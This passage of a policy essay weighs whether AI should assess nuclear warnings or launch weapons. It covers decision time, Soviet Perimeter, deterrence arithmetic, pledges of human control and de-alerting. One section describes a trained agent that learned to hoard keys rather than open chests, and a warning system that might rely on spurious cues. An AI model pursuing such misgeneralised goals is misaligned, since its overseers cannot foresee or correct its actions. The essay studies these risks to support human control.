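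O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the shortage of time was not new. He assessed each of the Russian weapons. The Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would have trouble getting near Washington. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten the capital, but they had been able to since the Cold War, when the Soviet Union had potentially dozens of submarines for the purpose. He thought Russia wanted the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defenses, as President Putin had openly said.

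This does not solve the problem of the six-minute cruise missile, although Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that such weapons were still in development. In *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, Andersen agreed with them that hypersonic missiles could halve the decision window again, but he expected some American forces, especially submarines, to survive a first strike. O'Brien made the same point about submarines. It is the strongest objection to the proposal, because a president who runs out of time can still retaliate later.

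O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to protect that ability. The government could use mobile command posts, duplicate its communications, and gain hours by restoring the ability to refuel the president's aircraft in flight. It could also send submarines to sea with a letter telling their captains what to do if the government is gone. The letter would still pre-delegate the decision, but to an officer who can look for other evidence before acting on it.

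O'Brien also doubted that an automated system would have usable data, because an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a crisis and attack sensors and communications once fighting began. A Go program always has the position of every piece, but a nuclear command system might be unable to determine whether a silent radar had broken down or been bombed. O'Brien asked how a system designed to ignore such gaps would do better than the people it replaced. He did not oppose military AI in general, and thought software that quickly connected related pieces of intelligence would be invaluable. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended.

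Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was not persuaded either. He said he could think of no stronger supporter of AI in the military than himself, but that nuclear command and control "is the one area I pause," according to Andersen.

People in a crisis might be less cautious about handing decisions to machines. Andersen described a war game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution designed in 2018, whose players have included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers. They learn that an enemy is considering a nuclear strike and may have a cyberweapon that can cut the president off from the nuclear forces. In many of the 115 games played by the time of his article, players who feared losing control wanted to fully automate nuclear launches. They seldom explained how to do this or whether it was possible before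 the crisis ended. Schneider took this as a sign that leaders would turn to AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding how uncertain the algorithms were. The game is evidence that automation appeals to people under pressure, which is a reason to decide before a crisis whether to automate.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials defended a more limited role for machines. Chris McGuire, who worked on arms control at the State Department, insisted that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expected AI to make many decisions, perhaps including some about further nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, formerly of the National Security Council, explained that in a general nuclear war people would struggle to keep track of which targets were already destroyed, while the president had to decide minute by minute. But the later decisions, which include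 whether to stop, are no more familiar than the first.

### Nobody has fought a nuclear war

Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk discussion, said he was not sure how much better he felt knowing that "a human being with white blood cells" would make the final decision. He had been reading about presidents with five minutes to choose a war plan, and about how far down the chain of command the authority might pass if Washington were destroyed. Like a machine, any of these people would be making the decision without practice.

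Neither machines nor people have any nuclear wars to learn from. The argument from symmetry uses this fact to reply to a common objection, that a person should decide because a machine lacks such experience. A rule against relying on inexperienced deciders would also exclude presidents, so it cannot help a government choose between a person and a machine.

The argument therefore refutes only the inference that people are superior because the machine lacks nuclear experience. It does not show that the machine is any good. Nor does it refute Parnas's claim that nobody could trust missile-defense software, because he never compared the software with a person. Similarly, a passenger might reasonably refuse to board with either of two pilots who have never flown a particular aircraft, even though both are equally inexperienced with it.

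The symmetry argument also does not show that people and machines are equal in everything else. A president has spent a lifetime dealing with people who bluff, panic and make mistakes, and some of that experience may carry over to a nuclear crisis. A machine may have studied more crises than any president and can consider them without fear. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, grant that handing decisions to AI could make them more rational. But they warn that a machine that is better than people at most things may still overlook something people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries can manipulate current systems. They cite the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, who thinks a machine built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided. His view is a conjecture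 about one case. Determining how well people judge under such pressure requires evidence that the symmetry argument does not provide.

The argument also leaves out what happens when the decider is too slow. A person who is still undecided when time runs out does not launch, while a machine always finishes in time, so the two will make different mistakes even if they judge equally well.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the machine and the person each misjudge one warning in 100, for real attacks and false alarms alike, but the person finishes in time in only half of cases. Suppose also that there are 100 false alarms for every real attack, and that a mistaken launch causes a loss of 1,000 units. The table shows the expected loss over 100 false alarms and one real attack.

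| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken launches | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of failing to respond promptly to the real attack | 1% | 50.5% |
| Expected loss if a late response costs 10 | about 1,000 | about 505 |
| Expected loss if a late response costs 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,005 |

If retaliation can wait, the slow person does half as much damage as the fast machine, even though the person's judgment is no better. The two do about equal damage only when a late response is as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Speed would be worth more if real attacks were more common, or if the machine were much better at recognizing false alarms. Defenders of the machine would have to show that one of these is true, and they can't do so by pointing out that people and machines are equally inexperienced.

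Machines could also bring a danger that has no close human equivalent. Michael Klare, a professor of peace and security studies, has warned of a "flash war", in which one country's AI misreads an event and begins to prepare a strike, another country's AI reacts to the preparations, and the two escalate before anyone can stop them. Andersen compares it to a stock-market flash crash. People can also frighten each other into a war, but this happens more slowly, so someone has a chance to call the other side.

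Another objection is that a machine cannot answer for its decision. O'Brien quoted an IBM training document from the 1970s, which warned that "a computer can never be held accountable." Although punishing a president after a nuclear war might be pointless or impossible, accountability also affects the decision beforehand, because a person who will have to live with the result has a reason to hesitate. The symmetry argument is about experience and does not answer this objection.

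### What the programmers put in

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program that served as Wiener's main example, thought Wiener had misunderstood what machines are. "A machine is not a genie," he replied in *Science* in September 1960 (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He wrote that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. In a longer excerpt in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, he rejects Wiener's view by name ("Wiener to the contrary"). When a machine seems to intend something, Samuel argued, the intention is its programmer's or follows from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer also wrote. He thought anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that people have no will.

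Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denied that AI was a threat to man and wrote that some problems that seemed to require human intelligence "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". He had not changed his mind two decades later. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) dismissed Wiener's later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and objected to blaming the computer for human failings. He admitted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. He also agreed with Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines come from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form.

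Samuel's reply is largely correct for a program that launches on written conditions. Someone chose the conditions, and anyone with access can read them. They may still produce an absurd result in a situation their author never imagined, but that result comes from what the author wrote.

His reply is less reassuring about systems that learn, such as his own program. He wrote its learning rule, but its weights depended on the games it played, so he could not have listed its moves in advance. Wiener had warned of strategies that programmers did not foresee, and a program can produce these without will or magic, even when its behavior follows entirely from what people put in.

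Modern systems widen this gap. Andersen mentions a program that researchers trained on a game in which players look for keys to unlock treasure chests. It played well until they changed the game so that there were more keys than chests. Then it hoarded keys, many of them useless, and only sometimes tried to open a chest. During training, collecting keys had been a good way to open chests, so the researchers had no reason to notice that the program had learned to pursue the keys themselves. People had chosen the reward, the training games and the learning procedure that together produced the hoarding, but nobody had written an instruction to hoard.

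A warning system could fail in the same way. Suppose that in all its training data, hostile missiles came from certain regions and harmless ones from others. The program might learn to rely on location, do very well in tests, and fail when an enemy launched from somewhere else. Samuel could truthfully say that people had put the error in. That would settle who was responsible and be a good reason to reject the excuse that "the computer decided." But a government needs to find such an error before it relies on the machine, and Samuel's point would not help it do so.

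### Small parts that engineers can test

Parnas had assumed that the software for a missile defense must work as a whole the first time. The government's advisers, the Eastport Study Group, answered in *Summer Study 1985* (1985) by questioning the design. The Strategic Defense Initiative had appointed this panel from industry, government and universities "to devise an appropriate computational/communications response" to the battle-management problem. Its task was to find a workable design and propose research to achieve it. This matters when reading its favorable conclusion, since nobody had asked the panel whether the problem was soluble.

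The panel preferred loose coordination, in which groups of sensors and weapons work mostly on their own and exchange only a little information. The critics tended to picture one enormous program that would track every missile and assign every weapon. With separate groups, engineers could test each one and use the results to estimate how the whole system would perform, and a fault in one group would be less likely to disable the others. The design would waste some shots, because two groups might fire at the same missile, but simpler software might justify the extra interceptors.

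This design is a serious answer to part of Parnas's case. Engineers cannot stage a nuclear attack, but they can fire one test missile at one group of sensors and interceptors, and repeat the test after each repair. The design also means that no program needs to know the state of the entire system during a battle.

However, the estimate for the whole system depends on whether its parts fail independently. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers of defense, each of which stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. Only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, would get through. Now suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that the attacker has a new decoy that defeats all three layers. The average share getting through rises to about 5.8%, but the real problem, which the average obscures, is that every warhead gets through in one war out of twenty. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because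 each would pass.

The parts are likely to fail together when they run the same software or when one group of engineers built the same assumption about enemy missiles into all of them. The parts also cannot be entirely separate, because sensors in different places may have to combine their sightings to locate a missile, and each exchange of data can carry an error from one part to another. Loose coordination makes a missile defense easier to build and repair, but the builders still don't know what the enemy will do. That is a smaller problem for a partial defense than for the near-perfect one Reagan wanted.

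### Threats that nobody can call off

The remaining argument is that a machine could help deter an attack. A government threatens retaliation so that it will never have to carry it out. But retaliating may do a country no good once the enemy's missiles have landed, and an enemy might hope that the country's leaders would be dead, confused or unwilling to respond. A machine that is certain to respond would remove that hope.

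A short calculation shows when this matters. Let q be the probability, in the attacker's estimate, that the victim will retaliate. Let G be the attacker's gain from an attack that goes unanswered and C its loss from one that is answered. The attack looks worthwhile when

(1 − q) × G > q × C

and the attacker is deterred when

q > G / (G + C).

If an attacker would lose 99 times as much from nuclear retaliation as it could gain from attacking, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. A country with submarines at sea can surely create that much risk without a machine. Automation is more useful to a government whose forces or leaders could be wiped out in a first strike, or one that makes a threat few people believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a limited conquest.

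Some states may have more reason than others to automate nuclear decisions. ChinaTalk's introduction to the discussion with Vaddi and McGuire describes an automated nuclear chain of command as something Russia needs and the United States does not. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they doubt every nuclear power would keep a promise to leave the decision to people.

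An automated system could also launch by mistake. Suppose automation lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from a to b and adds a yearly chance f of an accidental launch. It makes war less likely only if a − b is greater than f. If a is one in 1,000, even perfect deterrence would not offset an accident risk higher than that. Showing that the risk is lower would be very hard, because a system would have to run for about 3,000 years without a mistaken launch before its operators could be 95% confident that its yearly risk was below one in 1,000. Even this assumes that crises are no more dangerous than ordinary days.

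The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. Its leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill them before they could respond, so they built Perimeter. In Andersen's account, leaders would activate it during a nuclear crisis. If a command center outside Moscow then lost contact with the Kremlin, a device would check the air above the capital for flashes and radioactivity. If it found them, the system would launch all remaining Soviet missiles.

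Writers disagree about that last step. In Andersen's description no person is involved, while in Schwartz and Horowitz's an officer makes the decision. Lowther and McGiffin cite David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* for the view that Perimeter became "ultrafast and automated" after the Soviet leadership had given the order, but that could describe how launch commands were sent rather than who chose to launch. The accounts agree that the system did nothing until someone switched it on for a crisis, so even the most automatic version depended on an earlier human decision.

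Its present condition is also unclear. According to Andersen, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was on "combat duty". Lowther and McGiffin report that a former commander, Viktor Yesin, later described it as improved and functioning. Russian officers would have a reason to say this whether or not it was true, because the system can deter only enemies who believe it works.

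Perimeter might also have made the Soviet Union safer in one respect. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Any reliable way to retaliate later could provide this, including a surviving officer or submarine, so the benefit does not depend on a threat that nobody can call off.

In survey experiments released in 2025, Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more credible. One experiment used British members of Parliament and two used samples of the British public. Participants read about a crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and the researchers compared reactions to nuclear threats that relied on an automated launch system with reactions to threats that did not. They found that automation could make the threat more credible and participants more willing to back down.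 The effect fits the calculation above, since people might otherwise doubt a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia.

The result supports the psychological part of the argument, and it is more persuasive than a survey of the public alone because serving politicians took part. But people answering a questionnaire risk nothing and might behave differently with their own cities at stake. Participants could also take the description of the system as given, while a real government would have to convince an enemy that it had built such a machine and could not switch it off. The experiments did not test how often the machine would fail.

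The result is also difficult to use in defense of automation. In the scenario, the automated threat helps an invader keep what it has taken. Schwartz and Horowitz presented their findings as a warning that governments could use such systems for coercion, and called the practice extremely dangerous. If both sides in a crisis adopted it, neither could withdraw its threat or back down to save the other.

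### A hypothetical attack and a dispute over terms

The argument about time came up again in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic did not allow customers to use its models for autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that in early December 2025 a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, posed a hypothetical to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Michael asked whether, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them, Anthropic would refuse to help because of that rule.

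People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check. Michael was outraged. Landymore's *Anthropic Blowout With Military Involved Use of Claude for Incoming Nuclear Strike* summarizes a similar version from the *Washington Post*, in which the weapon was a nuclear-armed intercontinental ballistic missile and a defense official characterized Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out." That wording is the newspaper's paraphrase of the official's account, so it is not a reliable quotation from Amodei.

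Anthropic called the story "patently false." A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract language the company had proposed would have allowed its models to support missile defense. Sources familiar with Anthropic's position said it had offered an exception for that purpose. At a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in February 2026, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense. The public accounts do not establish what he said in December, but they show that by February Anthropic was offering to permit this use.

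The hypothetical was about intercepting missiles, and neither side proposed that Claude should choose or launch a nuclear retaliation. If Amodei did suggest a telephone call, nobody could have carried out that check in the few minutes available. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had offered permission in advance, which is the sensible way to handle a decision that cannot wait. But permission would not show that Claude could stop the missiles, which Michael assumed in his question.

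The wider dispute was over who sets the limits. *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on correspondence that emerged in one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon. Amodei wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses." McGuire pointed out in the ChinaTalk discussion that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only on the grounds that the technology was not yet ready. On missile defense, at least, the company had publicly accepted that a machine might have to act without waiting for a person.

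## The case for keeping people in command and giving them more time

Many people who would accept an automatic missile defense still want a person to decide whether to retaliate. Some add that a person with seven minutes to decide is a poor safeguard, and that governments should change their weapons and plans to give leaders hours or days. Several nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control but have done less to give leaders more time. Their endorsements usually leave them free to automate much of what comes before the decision.

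### Why a person should decide

Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses three Cold War crises to argue for keeping people in command. In 1962 almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet forces in Cuba, but he chose a naval blockade and a private deal. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. That November the Soviet Union readied nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised his superiors not to respond in kind. According to Brookings, a machine trained on the doctrine of the time might have recommended an attack or a nuclear alert in these cases.

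That is a guess about machines that did not exist, and Brookings concedes that a very good AI might have shown more restraint than some people. The cases are also weaker evidence about people in general than they first appear, because they are famous partly for having ended well. If Kennedy had followed most of his advisers, the United States would have bombed Cuba, and Brookings thinks a different officer in Petrov's place might well have drawn the wrong conclusion.

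Accountability and people's reluctance to start a catastrophe can justify keeping them in command even if they judge no better than the machine. Arguments based on political judgment and outside knowledge mostly require people to have some advantage over it.

The accountability argument is about who has the right to decide. Voters choose a president knowing that the job includes urgent decisions in unprecedented situations, and they can question candidates about this beforehand, but they don't elect the engineers who set a machine's threshold for acting. Even a machine with an excellent record would lack this authority, just as a brilliant foreign general has no right to command the US Army. The argument is weaker in countries where voters can't remove the leader. Accountability also doesn't guarantee real control, since a president who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds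 is accountable for a choice the machine has largely made.

Political judgment covers two abilities. One is predicting what another government intends, where a person needs to do better than the machine or at least add something to its estimate. The other is deciding what a country should be willing to lose, and for what. Past cases can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people value. The threshold rule expresses this choice through L_false and L_miss, which somebody still has to set even if a machine applies them.

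Outside knowledge gives a person an advantage over a machine, even if they reason no better. Petrov thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, because five would do little damage to Soviet forces and would still provoke retaliation. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a tense week, that a satellite alarm has a 50% chance of being real. If only one real attack in 100 would open with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms show only a few, then the small number cuts the probability of a real attack to about 1%.

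Programmers could give a machine the same rule if they thought of it in advance. A person's advantage is that they can use facts nobody thought to include, such as a conversation with the other leader that morning. But using such facts takes time, and a person who sees only the machine's screen may not know any.

Two deciders with the same evidence can agree on the probability of an attack and still act differently because one is reluctant to kill millions of people. The reluctant one behaves as if L_false were larger. This is an improvement if a mistaken launch would be much worse than a late response, although an enemy might also count on the reluctance. A person can be reluctant without anyone having specified it, but engineers could also build a reluctant machine by setting a high threshold for launching. The argument therefore favors people only to the extent that one doubts the builders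 would choose the right threshold or the machine would estimate the probability correctly.

### What governments have promised

Governments' promises of human control vary in legal force and in how much of the process they cover. A promise that covers only the launch decision would allow a machine to assess the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order.

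| Commitment | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy that a later administration can replace | Warning, advice and launch |
| French and British pledges | National policy | Warning, advice and launch |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Political promise | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | US statute, worded as a statement of policy | Carrying out the president's decisions |
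| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not binding | Command, control and communications systems |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | Statement of principle | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | Spoken, as described by a US official | Military decisions involving AI |

The Biden administration's 2022 review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because missile warnings and ranked lists of strike options both inform that decision. The promise does not rule out using AI for either task, but it requires a person to take part in any critical step.

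In July 2024 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed putting nearly the same words into law, according to the Congressional Record (2024). Congress enacted a narrower provision, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which the online AI policy archive AGORA lists as *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*. Under the section, it is US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section omits the word "informing" and includes a favorable opinion of using AI to strengthen early-warning networks and planning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, from Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, likewise describes it as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the final authorization.

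Section 1638 is a law, but it contains no penalty, inspection or reporting duty. Markey and Representative Ted Lieu described it in stronger terms in a September 2026 letter to President Trump, quoted in the National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China's pledge on human control*. They wrote that the United States "already requires" that AI not compromise the principle of a human in the loop. The section does not use the phrase "human in the loop" and covers only human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

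The gap matters because the military already uses AI in the work that Section 1638 leaves out. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) cites the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI had become integral to the command's mission for analyzing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, warned that the resulting speed could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of the decisions themselves. Weaker oversight of the plans would also limit a president's control, because the president chooses from strikes prepared in advance.

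On November 16, 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement is not legally binding, and it covers only the final decision, so China could completely automate its warning system without breaking it. Brookings calls it an excellent policy, but Brookings is not a neutral judge, because it spent five years preparing for such an agreement in unofficial talks with Tsinghua University. Brookings also warns that a rule about nuclear launches would not have stopped a machine from ordering the conventional air strikes that Kennedy's advisers wanted in 1962, which might have started a nuclear war.

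A year later, in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded that human control and oversight extend to all of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

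In committee, 118 countries voted for the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United Nations record lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which means China abstained.

The votes are poor evidence that these states want machines to launch their weapons. France and Britain voted no, although the resolution notes their policy of keeping people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. That policy is broader than the US–China promise. American officials objected to the UN's role. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation warned that a companion resolution on military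 AI could lead to global governance with centralized control over the technology. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that in October 2026 the United States was still arguing that the UN was the wrong place to discuss the subject.

Russia's position is harder to determine. It inherited Perimeter and voted against the resolution, which mentions promises by the United States, China, France and Britain but none by Russia. This doesn't prove that Russia lacks a rule requiring a human decision. Among the other nuclear-armed states, India told the UN in October 2026 that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Pakistan called for human control over military AI in that month's debate, though its reported remarks concerned the use of AI to identify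 targets.

The states most willing to accept a broad rule have no nuclear weapons. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning them called for human control and listed early warning among their concerns. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) reports.

Meanwhile, the United States and China had resumed talks. In their accounts of Trump and Xi's September 2026 meeting at the White House, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither measure came with enforcement or verification.

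After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This sounds broader than the 2024 promise and could cover the kind of conventional attacks Brookings worried about. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), mentions only keeping AI "under human control". Nobody outside the talks can tell whether "involved" means approving an attack, supervising it or having designed the system.

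Russia joined the United States and China in a declaration on the same trip. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, without setting a date. President Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026) lists the declaration's four points, none of which deals with AI or with how quickly missiles can launch.

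### Checking that a person is in control

Even a binding treaty would be difficult to enforce, because a foreign inspector could measure little that shows whether humans are in control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with nuclear arms control. A 1987 US-Soviet treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Experts from both countries could check the instrument and agree on what the reading meant.

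No comparable test exists for AI. Researchers are developing methods to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. Even with a perfect method, a government could replace the software after the inspectors left, and examining the software would not show whether the officer in charge studies its output or approves it automatically.

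Several proposals from 2026 therefore aim for less than full verification. War on the Rocks suggests judging the US–China talks as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to make their activities more transparent and to communicate in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz also see a role for such measures because AI may be changing too quickly for a conventional treaty. The UN resolution called on nuclear states to publish their rules on human control and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

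These promises would be more informative if governments said which steps require a person's approval, how long that person normally has, what other evidence they can see, and whether the system stops or continues if they do nothing. A rival could not confirm all of this, but it could compare specific claims with exercises, leaks and intelligence more easily than a general assurance that humans are in control. Saying what happens if the person does nothing would be particularly useful, because it distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop.

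Such transparency has limits. A country that revealed exactly how long its officers take to confirm a warning would help an enemy plan an attack to arrive before they finish. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also predicts that rivalry and uneven commitments will restrict what the UN effort can achieve. Inspectors can check the weapons themselves more reliably because they can see whether a missile has a warhead on it, which is one attraction of the proposals to give leaders more time.

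### How to lengthen the decision window

AI could give a president more time by speeding up the assessment of a warning, as Mineiro argued in her debate with Scharre. But *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning at a UN forum that military AI might leave leaders less time to weigh their options and calm a crisis. Neither side gains time to think if both use the minutes they save to act sooner.

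A more reliable approach is to remove the reason for hurrying, which Borning traced to reliance on missiles in fixed silos. A president who waits may lose those missiles. Launch under attack avoids the loss but requires the president to act before any explosion has confirmed the attack.

Submarines at sea do not create the same pressure, and the threshold rule can show how much difference this makes. Let V be the loss if a country became unable to retaliate at all, and let s be the probability that it could still retaliate adequately after absorbing the attack. If delay itself costs little, the loss from waiting is

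L_miss = (1 − s) × V

and prompt launch is the better choice only when

p > L_false / (L_false + (1 − s) × V).

The table uses invented losses of 1,000 for both L_false and V.

| Chance of retaliating adequately later (s) | Loss from waiting | Launch promptly when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 500 | about 67% |
| 90% | 100 | about 91% |
| 99% | 10 | about 99% |

A president who believed the 91% figure from the earlier two-sensor example should wait if the chance of retaliating later was above about 90%. With the 9% figure, which allowed for faults that satellites and radars share, waiting would be right even if no forces survived.

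Waiting is so valuable after a warning of nuclear attack because it shows whether the attack is real. Within half an hour the warheads have either landed or not, and a president with surviving submarines can then respond to a known attack. The decision would still be unprecedented, but leaders could gather evidence, talk to the other government, check a machine's output and notice a mistake before acting on it. More time to decide does not help with interception.

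For s to be high, somebody with the authority to order retaliation has to survive along with the submarines and be able to reach their crews. O'Brien's suggestions of mobile command posts and duplicate communications are therefore as much a part of this position as the submarines are. They would cost money, but they would reduce the pressure to launch early without giving a machine any new authority.

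The simplest way for governments to give leaders more time to decide is to stop planning to launch under attack, while leaving the missiles ready to fire. In 2013 the Obama administration told planners to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but it kept the option. A government could also take missiles off alert by making a physical change that takes crews hours or days to reverse, such as storing the warheads separately. This would prevent a hasty launch whether the order came from a frightened president, a rogue officer or a faulty program. Changing only the target data would add much less delay, because crews can load new targets within minutes.

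Nuclear-armed states have lowered their alert levels before. President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and several hundred older missiles off alert in 1991, and the Soviet Union announced similar steps soon afterward. Britain says its missile submarines are normally at several days' notice to fire. According to News India Times, India has promoted a UN resolution since 1998 that calls for nuclear weapons to be taken off alert and no longer aimed at targets.

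A country could also retire its silo missiles and rely on submarines and aircraft, but US law makes this difficult. Since fiscal 2017, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act moved this minimum into the permanent US Code. The federation calls the number arbitrary. The requirement preserves a large force that an enemy could destroy in its silos, although it does not oblige a president to fire the missiles on warning.

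### The risks of waiting

Defenders of prompt launch reply that the United States could lose most of its land-based missiles by waiting. They are right, and how much the loss matters depends on what the missiles are for. If they are meant to guarantee devastating retaliation, submarines can provide it later. If they are meant to destroy enemy weapons that have not yet been fired, an hour's delay may defeat that purpose, so L_miss is larger than the table assumes. Even then, the benefit of launching promptly is uncertain, because some of the enemy's silos would already be empty and the American missiles might hit nothing useful.

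Better sensors, perhaps with AI to interpret their data, could also make submarines easier to find, which would reduce s and bring back the pressure to fire the silo missiles quickly. A government that relied on submarines alone would then have few alternatives. This is a reasonable argument for keeping more than one kind of force, but it does not show that the other force must be ready to launch within minutes. Even missiles that stay in their silos complicate an attack. If an attacker needed two warheads for each one, destroying 400 missiles would use 800 warheads and still leave the submarines.

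Taking missiles off alert has a different danger. Suppose two countries store their warheads away from their missiles, and one can put them back in a day while the other needs two. In a crisis, the faster country would have a day to attack the other's missiles before they were armed. Knowing this, the slower country might start returning its warheads at the first sign of trouble. Its rival would see them being moved and do the same, and each could mistake the other's precaution for preparations to attack.

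The danger of such a race again depends on which other weapons could survive an attack. Two countries with secure submarines would gain little by finishing first, so their leaders could let the other side get ahead. Countries that depend on land-based missiles would have more to fear. Russia keeps a larger share of its weapons on land than the United States does, so the same rule would carry different risks for the two countries.

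The comparison also has to include the danger of staying on alert. Let f be the yearly probability of a mistaken launch that lower alert would prevent, c the yearly probability of a crisis serious enough to start a race back to alert, and r the probability that such a race leads to nuclear war when staying on alert would have avoided it. Lower alert is safer overall when

f > c × r.

If a serious crisis comes once a decade and a race turns one such crisis in 100 into a war, the risk of war from a race is one in 1,000 a year. Lower alert would then have to reduce the yearly risk of a mistaken launch by at least that much. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has the records to measure the real ones. Critics of lower alert can describe plausible ways for a race to go wrong, and supporters can cite past false alarms, but neither gives a reliable rate.

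A government could avoid the race by keeping its missiles ready but deciding not to launch them on warning alone. An enemy could not verify this decision, but much of the benefit would remain even if the enemy did not believe it, because the government's own president would no longer have to decide in seven minutes. However, the missiles would still be ready to fire, so a president who panicked could abandon the policy within those seven minutes.

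## Whether simulation and general knowledge can replace experience

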